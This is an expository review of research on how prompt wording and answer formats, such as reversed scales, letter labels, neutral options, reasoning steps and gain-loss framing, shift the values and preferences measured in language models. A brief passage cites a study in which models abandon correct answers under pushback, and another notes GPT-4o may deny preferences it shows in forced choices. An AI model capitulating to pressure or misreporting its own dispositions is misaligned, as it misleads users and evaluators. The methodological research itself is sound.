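| Template | Effect on the agreement score |
|---|---|
| Asks which statement is closer to the model's own view | Range changes by at most 0.15 |
| Adds that there is no right answer | Range changes by at most 0.15 |
| Letters replace numbers | Range shrinks by 0.04 to 0.19 after supervised training alone, and by 0.31 to 0.60 after further training |
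| Options reversed, numbers still counting up from 1 | Trend reverses in most cases |

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across the training mixtures. Its maximum is 1, so a loss of 0.31 to 0.60 means much of the trained opinion disappeared when the model had to answer with a letter. The models that lost this much had learned first from example answers and then from comparisons between answers or from rewards.

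Reversing the options had a more striking effect, as models trained mostly on one group's opinions then tended to give the other group's answers. The study concludes that the models had learned preferences for option labels, but the reversal changed each option's label and position together, so they may have learned positions instead. That could explain why the opinions mostly survived the change to letters after supervised training alone, since a model that had learned to pick the third option could do so whether it was labelled 3 or C. Paraphrases of the questions used for these results were in the training data, so the models may also have memorised a number for each question.

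The trained models' preferences for particular option numbers carried over to an unrelated task. WinoGrande is a set of word puzzles with two numbered options, and "1" is correct in 51% of the puzzles the study used. The models chose it from 13% to 95% of the time. On MMLU, where the options have letters, they chose each option about equally often. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) found a related preference for certain letters in Qwen and Llama models, which chose A and B too often on a ten-option test after training on two-option questions.

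The opinion study also tested the five templates on three ordinary chat models without its special training. Answers to the reversed template differed most from the rest, on 47% to 51% of questions. The published averages imply that answers to the other four templates, including the one with letters, differed from one another on about 26% to 35%. The models are small, and the study doesn't report how often their answers change when the same template is repeated.

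### When the number carries meaning

On a rating scale, the numbers that label the options can also carry meaning. The table shows three ways to alter a numbered version of the leisure item, and what each does to "Very important".

| Version | First line | Last line | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1. Very important | 4. Not at all important | |
| Numbers move with the words | 4. Not at all important | 1. Very important | Place |
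| Only the words move | 1. Not at all important | 4. Very important | Place and number |
| Only the numbers move | 4. Very important | 1. Not at all important | Number |

In the bottom two versions, a higher number means greater importance, so a model that links high numbers with "more" may misread the original but not these two. If its answer changes between versions, it may have misunderstood the scale rather than preferred a particular symbol. The opinion study also used questions with ordered answers, but it moved only the words, whereas Rupprecht and colleagues moved each number together with its words.

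On some scales, the answer is a number. *ExpertIVS* (2026) includes a survey question about whether science matters in daily life, with answers from 1 ("completely disagree") to 10 ("completely agree"). If a researcher swaps the meanings of the two ends, a consistent model's answer should change from 8 to 3, because each new answer is 11 minus the old one. Comparing the raw numbers would wrongly count that model as inconsistent. A model that gives 5 both times has shifted slightly, from just below the midpoint to just above it on the original scale.

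One way to avoid the problem is to remove the numbers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave models Schwartz's portraits with the six answers written as phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", listed once in each direction. The model had to reply with the phrase itself, so reversing the list changed only the order of the answers.

The order of the options may be part of how people understand a questionnaire. *Stance Drift* (2026) keeps the usual order from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" for its main results and treats any effect of that order as part of normal communication. Reversing the order moved its summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584. Keeping the usual order makes sense for predicting how a model will answer an ordinary questionnaire, but it is riskier for measuring values, because a model that favours the first option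 will seem to agree strongly with any statement.

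## Answer formats: scales, neutral options and room to explain

Researchers also choose what counts as an answer. For the leisure item, they can use a four-point or five-point scale, include or omit a neutral option, ask for a number or for words, and let the model explain its answer or tell it not to.

### Survey questions and cover letters

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested most of these choices on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs of each prompt.

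The first experiment used 180 opinion questions with four-point answers, for which survey results from 15 countries were also available. One test reversed the words but not the numbers, so that 1 meant "Very important" in one version and "Not at all important" in the other. Another test asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. All five models' answers changed significantly when only the format changed.

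Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Changing the answer format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would shift a model's average by 0.114. A shift of that size could change which country the model seems to resemble. These shifts don't show that models are less steady than people, because the survey results can't reveal how people would have answered a reversed scale.

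The second experiment tested for cultural preferences in hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote 100 technology-sector cover letters for each of six cultural dimensions in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, which gave 600 pairs. The models then compared two letters or rated each separately, on scales of four, five or six points. They took the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and gave ratings with or without reasons. The table shows the effect of each change in format. Asterisks mark effects that would arise less than 1% of the time if the format made no difference.

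| Cultural dimension | Compared or separate | Number of points | Role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
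| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

The number of points on the scale had only small effects, all below 0.114, and some of these may come from the scoring. "Very likely" scored 1 as the top answer on the four- and five-point scales, but 0.8 as the second-highest answer on the six-point scale. The effect here is the standard deviation of the three average ratings, so a model that rated a letter "very likely" every time would show an effect of 0.094, larger than any in that column.

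Changing the role had effects well above 0.114 on three dimensions, with the largest on long-term orientation. The hiring manager's prompt also described an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", and a manager there might reasonably prefer a letter with a long-term outlook. The role change may therefore not be trivial, although Khan and colleagues describe these variations that way.

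Asking for reasoning had the largest effects, but the models may have given their ratings first and explained them afterwards. The instruction was to write two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating, but the answer layout below it put the rating first.

The size of the reasoning effects is also doubtful. For two formats, the published formula is $|w_1\mu_1 - w_2\mu_2|$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average ratings and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each format's share of the answers. With equal shares and ratings from 0 to 1, the effect cannot exceed 0.5, so the 0.770 must come from unequal shares or a wider scale. With unequal shares, the formula gives an effect even when the averages are identical. For example, it gives 0.2 when the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and both averages are 0.5. The significance tests are more reliable because they keep the shares fixed while shuffling the answers,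 and they support an effect of reasoning on three of the six dimensions.

Comparing two letters directly produced more extreme preferences than rating them separately, partly because a model that rates both letters "very likely" shows no preference, even if it would favour one in a direct comparison. These ratings ran from −1 to 1, twice the width of the survey scale, so the largest effect in that column, 0.168, equals 0.084 on a 0-to-1 scale.

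Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer the survey questions as a typical person from each country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human results as the countries were from each other. With a prompt optimised by software, they were still 1.94 times as far. Part of this distance comes from the format, because a national average can fall anywhere on the scale, but a single reply must be one of four points.

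### A ranking of lives that disappears with a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to work out how many lives from one country GPT-4o would trade for lives from another. They varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Here $U_X(N)$ is the utility of saving $N$ people from country $X$, $a_X$ sets how fast utility grows with the number of people, and $b_X$ is the utility of saving one. If two countries have the same slope $a$, saving one person from the first has the same utility as saving $R$ people from the second when

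$$R = e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}.$$

This method implies that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranks American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly, and conclude that the biases are deeply ingrained.

The exponential in the formula can turn a mild preference into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose saving ten times as many people raises utility by only 0.5, and one country's curve lies 0.5 above another's. The exchange rate is then ten to one. But if the two variances in the Thurstonian model add to 1, then with equal numbers of lives at stake the model would choose the favoured country only 69% of the time. A ten-to-one rate can therefore reflect a weak response to the number of lives as much as a strong preference between countries.

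Khan and colleagues retested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries at a temperature of 1. They asked it to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using two scales. One scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, and the other left out that option. They presented every pair of countries three times in each order, which gave 330 replies per scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale.

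Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format produced the ranking. On this reading, GPT-4o treats the lives as equal, and some weak association decides the answer when the prompt rules out a tie. A person who had to choose between two strangers might also lean one way but still be unwilling to let ten people die to save one.

But the neutral answer could be a trained response. Developers have good reason to train a chatbot not to rank people by nationality, and a firm rule would produce identical answers in 330 replies. A habit of choosing the first option would not explain the forced ranking, because it would cancel out over the two orders. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities for outcomes correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and prompts with typing errors. All these checks kept the forced choice, however, so they cannot show whether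 the preferences would survive a neutral option.

The retest compared one life with one life, but exchange rates involve unequal numbers of lives. A better test would keep the neutral option and make one group slightly larger. The table shows what three simple hypotheses predict for a model that ranks Japan far above the United States under forced choice.

| People saved | Lives count equally | Japanese lives count more | Rule against ranking nationalities |
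|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from Japan or 10 from the US | No preference | Japan | No preference |
| 10 from Japan or 11 from the US | US | Japan | No preference |
| 11 from Japan or 10 from the US | Japan | Japan | No preference |

If the model still answered "No preference" with 100 people on one side and 10 on the other, it would probably be following a rule, but it could also rank nationalities in a way that this answer doesn't show. To check, a researcher could have the model rate the urgency of rescue cases one at a time, varying only the nationality, and compare the average ratings. With open-weight models, the researcher could also check the small probabilities of the two "somewhat prefer" answers when the neutral answer is the most likely. If these favored the same nationality as the forced ranking, whichever option came first, the tendency would not depend on forcing a choice.

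The evidence so far does not settle the question. In an online reply to critics, Mazeika wrote that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before choosing. Reasoning might let a model work out that lives are equal, or it might lead the model to apply a rule it learned in training. A critic who reworded the forced-choice question found much smaller differences between countries in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the size of the exchange rates depends on more than the missing neutral option.

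*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect what models do, using outcomes that included saving people from different countries. Judges compared pairs of models' work, one linked to a high-utility outcome and the other to a low-utility one, without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 comparisons, the utilities had no clear effect on quality, even though the average utility gap between the paired outcomes was large, at 2.18. This counts against the idea that the utilities act as general motives. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had to decide whom to rescue.

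### Reasoning before the answer

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. Four small models answered 143 World Values Survey questions, either with a number alone or with a justification followed by a number. Libovický ran both versions at temperature zero and with random sampling, then compared the average answers with those of American respondents. The table gives the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower figures mean closer agreement.

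| Model | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, sampled | Number only, temperature 0 | Reasoning first, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.082 | 0.199 |

For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, but with reasoning at temperature zero, it was much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. The square roots of Mistral's two differences give typical differences of 0.15 and 0.43, so its answers in the second setting were almost half the scale away from Americans' answers.

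Reasoning brought three of the four models' answers closer to those of Americans when replies were sampled, but only two at temperature zero. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with dozens of sampled replies, partly because chatbot users usually see longer answers. That is a good reason to let the model explain itself, but closer agreement with Americans isn't one if the aim is to find out what the model's own answers favour.

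Libovický also examined which answers tend to go together. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger part in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each conversation as a respondent and measured how far the correlations between the models' answers were from those between Americans' answers. The distances ranged from 1.17 to 2.13, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations. With sampling, reasoning brought Qwen's correlations closer to the American ones, from 2.13 to 1.25, but moved Mistral's further away, from 1.17 to 1.62. Mistral's average answers moved closer at the same time, so comparing averages alone would miss the change in its correlations.

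### Short choices and long arguments

Models can also seem to hold different values in a short choice and a long answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the two formats in five families of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her health status. Each action stood for several values, such as honesty and courage on one side and privacy and independence on the other. Nair and Wang estimated the strength of 301 values with TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players from the results of team games. A value's rating rises when the model chooses an action that stands for it.

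For the long form, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those for the values it preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared on average. The long-form scores correlated only weakly with the short-form scores. Scores from the three long-form lengths also agreed weakly overall, although the 10- and 20-argument scores agreed better with each other than with the 5-argument scores. Models trained to follow instructions were more consistent between short and long answers than the plain text-completion versions.

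Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. The order of arguments is an indirect measure of preference, and it leaves out how the model treats each argument. Qwen2-7B sometimes wrote an argument for avoiding conflict and then countered it with respect and trust, which it had favoured in its short answers. Random error also lowers correlations. If only half the variance in each set of scores reflected real differences between values, the two sets would correlate at 0.5 even if the underlying preferences were identical.

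Nair and Wang checked how well ten long answers to the same prompt agreed. OLMo-7B's answers were inconsistent, which may explain the weak correlation between its short and long answers. The other models were more consistent, so sampling noise is a less likely explanation for theirs. Their answers were also more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and technology. A short questionnaire on public issues may therefore predict the values in a model's longer answers particularly poorly.

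### Replies that a program cannot read

Rewording a prompt can also make a model ignore the requested format. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models from 2025 a set of 150 questions, each with five rewordings, at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to the reworded versions contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell outside the allowed answers. That would mean no reply named a wrong but valid option, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes.

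The questions had correct answers, but in a survey the same failure could look like a change of values. Suppose a model agrees with 70 of 100 statements under each of two wordings. Under the second wording, it gives 40 of its agreements in sentences that the program cannot read, but it still gives every disagreement as the single word "disagree". If the program drops the unreadable replies, 30 agreements and 30 disagreements remain, so measured agreement falls from 70% to 50% although the model's positions have not changed. Dividing the unreadable replies equally among the options, as Shen and colleagues do, would also give 50% here.

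Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) examined the answer and its format separately in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The table shows how often three of the models produced readable JSON with the original prompt and with three paraphrases of it.

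| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

When Maiti and Chowdhury looked for the category anywhere in the reply, Llama and Qwen often gave the same category for more than 90% of articles under the original prompt and a paraphrase. A program that accepted only readable JSON would have missed most of that agreement. The study also limited replies to 150 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation may not have finished the JSON.

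Accuracy scores can hide the same problem. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) counts unreadable replies as wrong but also reports how often replies are readable. Averaged over seven tasks, Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between its best and worst prompt layouts, while its share of readable replies differed by 97 points. Much of the apparent loss of ability may therefore have come from replies that the scoring could not read.

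More flexible grading can still put a reply in the wrong category. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), models answered a question and then faced pushback in several wordings. With one wording, 0.9% of replies counted as abandoning the original answer under the grading rules, compared with 25% to 30% with three others. Many of those replies had only rejected a premise. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. A second round of grading separated these replies from real withdrawals. A values survey needs a similar check to avoid counting "I have no leisure time" as a statement that leisure is unimportant.

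## Gain and loss framing

Describing a programme by how many people it saves or by how many it fails to save often changes which programme people choose, even though the outcomes are the same. Tversky and Kahneman published the standard example in 1981, and researchers have since adapted it for language models.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine an outbreak likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group,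 78% took the gamble. All four options leave 200 survivors on average.

The two psychologists had already proposed an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and not by the final total. In the version they published in 1992, a change of $x$ from the reference point has the value

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

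Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before, so saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200. The factor of 2.25 makes losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The table applies the formula to the disease problem, using the stated probabilities.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
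| Lives saved | $200^{0.88} = 105.9$ | $\tfrac13 \times 600^{0.88} = 92.8$ | Certain option |
| Lives lost | $-2.25 \times 400^{0.88} = -438.5$ | $-\tfrac23 \times 2.25 \times 600^{0.88} = -417.7$ | Gamble |

On this account, the wording matters because it sets the reference point. It leads people to compare "200 saved" with everyone dying and "400 die" with nobody dying. The reversal comes entirely from the exponent, and with an exponent of 1 the options would tie in both versions. The factor of 2.25 doesn't contribute because it multiplies both options in the second row. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but with the 1992 estimates the same option still scores higher in each row. Those estimates come from choices about money, so the scores illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how anyone values lives.

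### Are the two versions equivalent?

This explanation depends on the two versions describing the same outcomes, which some psychologists dispute. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read the number as a minimum, so that "200 saved" means at least 200 and "400 die" means at least 400. Someone who therefore expects 250 survivors from the first description and 150 from the second should switch from the certain option to the gamble, which saves 200 on average in both versions, even if their attitude to risk stays the same.

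In Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the problem specified exact numbers. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect remained strong in people who had learned, through instructions and quizzes, to fill in the missing half correctly. Reading the numbers as minimums may therefore explain some of the reversals, but probably not all.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised a different objection in 2006. Even if two descriptions are equally true, a speaker's choice between them can carry information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was once full. An official who describes a programme by its deaths may be hinting that it is a poor one. An experimenter who assigns the wording at random isn't hinting at anything, but neither a person nor a language model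 can tell from a single prompt that the wording was random.

These objections make a framing effect weaker evidence of irrationality, but the measurement is still unreliable, because a researcher who used only one wording would get a different result from one who used only the other.

### Six models and four emergencies

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested a problem closely resembling the disease problem. In their four scenarios, an outbreak put 600 people at risk, a financial threat $600,000, a storm 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always saved a third of the total, and the risky option saved either everything or nothing. The chance of saving everything was one in three in two scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

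The original outbreak and fund scenarios used gain wording, while the storm and wildfire scenarios used loss wording. Comparing only these would not have separated the effect of wording from the effect of topic, so Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each scenario in the opposite wording. Each model answered every version 30 times at a temperature of 1, with the two options in random order. They analysed 11,519 choices, including those from the paraphrases and the conditions with extra information.

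The table shows the share of safe choices when the model had no extra information, and the gap between gain and loss wording when it could read up to two, three or four information cards before choosing. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
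| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models chose the gamble more often under loss wording, as people do. The gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points, which is far too large to be sampling noise with 120 answers per wording. A flip rate based on each model's most common answer overall would have missed the shift in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because both chose the safe option more often than not under both wordings.

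The exact sentences mattered too. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept its gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model.

The seven cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected, with one line about each option. The gap between gain and loss wording was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but that doesn't show that information makes models less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that most of the added details count against the gamble. The cards may therefore have given models that gamble under loss wording several reasons to choose the safe option instead. Since the models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, a general push towards safety would mainly change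 their choices under loss wording and so shrink the gap by itself.

The cards also mixed gain and loss wording, as the benefits card described what each option would keep and the worst-case card described what it would lose. The models answered in one step without cards but in two steps with them, so the change in format may account for part of the drop. The format stayed the same between two and four cards, and the gap shrank in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 points in GPT-4o-mini.

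For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one prompt, the outbreak scenario in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs on that prompt and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% on every other scenario. Without the outbreak topic, their gaps were 3 points or less. The models may have recognised a famous problem from their training text or reacted to the explicit mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand add that the two outbreak versions may not be exact complements, because one mentions only the people saved and the other only the people who die. The dispute over equivalence therefore applies to nearly all of the remaining effect in these two models.

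They also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The students saw no mirrored versions and always got the gain scenarios first, so topic, order and fatigue could all have contributed to this 19-point gap.

### Advice under a stated probability

People who ask a chatbot for advice are more likely to describe one step they are thinking of taking than to present two programmes and a table of survivors. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied such requests using 240 scenarios from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome,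 and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario was written in gain, loss and neutral versions at four probability levels, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain, at temperature zero. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32.4%. Only 42 cases (0.63%) switched between yes and no, and nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

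| Gain wording | Loss wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| Any other change | | 171 |

The first two rows make up 92% of the changes, and in both the loss wording produced more cautious advice. The rate of direct reversals was low, and the other changes were mostly one-step moves toward caution. The models also rated the proposed action as riskier under loss wording, by 0.29 points on average on a five-point scale. This shift was largest (0.54 points) when the chance of success was 20% and smallest (0.11) when it was 80%.

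Loss wording made models more willing to gamble in the disease-type scenarios but less willing to recommend a risky step in the advice prompts. These results are compatible because the wording describes different things. In the disease problem, it describes both options, and a certain loss looks especially bad. It describes only the step under consideration in the advice prompts, which don't mention the alternative of doing nothing. Psychologists treat framing a risky choice and framing a single attribute as separate effects, so these results don't support a general claim that loss wording makes models seek risk.

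Sher and McKenzie's objection is also stronger here. Someone who tells an adviser that an investment has a 40% chance of not working out may be expressing doubt, and the adviser could reasonably take that into account. The loss version also always contains the word "not", so negation could cause part of the effect. Rewording it as "a 40% chance that it will fail" would help to separate the effect of negation from that of framing, though "fail" is stronger than "not lead to a positive outcome".

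Zhang and colleagues checked for sampling noise by running each prompt three times on three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 32 of the scenarios, rewritten in a more conversational style. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Most of the disagreement between the two versions is therefore an effect of the wording. The recommendation changed in 56.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 32.0% for Claude and 14.1% for Gemini.

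### Stating both probabilities

Two remedies were tested on the same three models. One gave the model both probabilities in a standard sentence, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The other kept the original gain or loss wording but added an instruction to work out the complementary probability and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative.

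| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Shift in rated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| With an instruction to ignore the frame | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| With both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |

The comparison nearly guarantees that stating both probabilities will appear to work almost perfectly. According to the appendix, the gain version and the loss version both become the same standard sentence. Since the rest of the scenario is unchanged, the model answers the same prompt twice, and the 6.7% change rate is close to the 7.1% retest baseline. The result therefore doesn't show that models weigh the two probabilities evenly when they see both.

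A harder test would reverse the standard sentence so that the 40% comes first. If recommendations then changed more often than on a retest, the order of the two halves would still be affecting them. The standard sentence is still useful, because two users who describe the same odds differently would get the same advice. It also answers Mandel's objection, because it leaves nothing for the reader to fill in. But it is only one of several possible wordings, and the advice it produces could be closer to the gain answer or to the loss answer.

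Telling these models to disregard the frame removed only about a third of the changes. This was a harder test of the instruction because the two prompts still differed.

### Reasoning models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models chose between lotteries and found two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering, behaved much like an agent that always maximises the expected payoff, and changing gains to losses hardly affected their consistency. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive to this change, more so than the 360 people who made the same choices. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference.

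This seems to conflict with the advice study, in which GPT-5 changed 33.4% of its recommendations, slightly more than the average. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 can't fully explain this, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed 32.6% of its recommendations in the advice study.

A better explanation is that the two studies use "frame" in different senses. Ge and colleagues used three pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the model chose between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. In the loss version, it chose between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. These versions have different outcomes, so this is not gain-loss framing in the sense of the disease problem, where both versions describe the same outcomes.

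Their consistency score also rewards a mirrored choice. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares of answers that pick a given lottery in the two versions, the score for one pair is

$$1 - \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|.$$

The table works out the score for three simple rules on the pair above.

| Rule | When winning | When losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
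| Take the best expected payoff | Gamble (4,000 on average) | Certain loss (3,500) | 1 |
| Play safe with gains, gamble with losses | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always play safe | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |

The second rule is the typical human pattern that prospect theory describes, and it produces the reversal in the disease problem. Because this rule gets a perfect score here, a high score cannot show that a model would resist the reversal. However, the reasoning models closely matched expected payoffs, which suggests that they were following the first rule.

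That rule is also less useful in the other experiments. Each of the three lottery pairs has an option with the better expected payoff, so a model can calculate an answer in both versions. In the disease problem, the expected numbers of survivors are equal, so the rule does not favour either option. In the advice prompts, the model has nothing to calculate because the user does not say how good success or how bad failure would be. A reasoning model must then use its own judgement, which the wording can influence.

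The lotteries also forced a choice between A and B, while the advice prompts allowed "uncertain". GPT-5 switched directly between yes and no in only 1.5% of cases, so almost all of its changes were to or from "uncertain", an answer the lottery task did not offer. Some of these changes may have been noise, because the advice study did not include GPT-5 in its repeated runs.

So both findings can be right. Reasoning seems to protect a model from framing effects when the problem contains enough numbers to determine the choice, but much less when it doesn't. The disease-type scenarios don't test this directly, because Chandramouli and Gernand included no reasoning models and switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking step.

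### Attitudes to risk and rankings of values

A model that picks the certain option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording has changed its attitude to risk, but not necessarily what it values. In both versions it can prefer 600 survivors to 200, and 200 to none, and differ only in how much risk it accepts for a chance of the best result. The reversal also does not show whether the model puts lives above money, because the outbreak options all concern lives and the reserve-fund options all concern money.

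Framing is a bigger concern for a study of value rankings when the wording favours one value over another. Suppose a town must choose between two plans. Plan 1 cuts 200 of 500 jobs and leaves a forest untouched, while Plan 2 spares the jobs and clears 40 of the forest's 100 hectares. The prompt can describe either cut by what remains or by what is lost. The table shows the choices of a model that firmly values the jobs more, and those of a model that only avoids whichever plan is described in terms of a loss.

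| Plan 1 in the prompt | Plan 2 in the prompt | Values jobs more | Avoids the word "loses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 300 jobs | Keeps 60 hectares | Plan 2 | No preference |
| Keeps 300 jobs | Loses 40 hectares | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| Loses 200 jobs | Keeps 60 hectares | Plan 2 | Plan 2 |
| Loses 200 jobs | Loses 40 hectares | Plan 2 | No preference |

A researcher who used only the second row would conclude that the second model puts forests above jobs, and one who used only the third row would conclude the opposite. This reversal does not require a gamble. The lottery, emergency and advice experiments did not test for such reversals, so their large effects cannot show how often framing changes the way a model ranks its values.

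### Moral questions, inaction and the word "no"

Moral dilemmas come closer to testing a ranking because they set one value against another. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on dilemmas between self-interest and the greater good, and between the best overall consequences and a moral rule. The first experiment gave 22 such problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

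The models showed a stronger *omission bias*, or preference for inaction over action, than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in problems about the greater good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. They would therefore choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time on a questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, and about 99% of the time on one where altruism always meant doing nothing.

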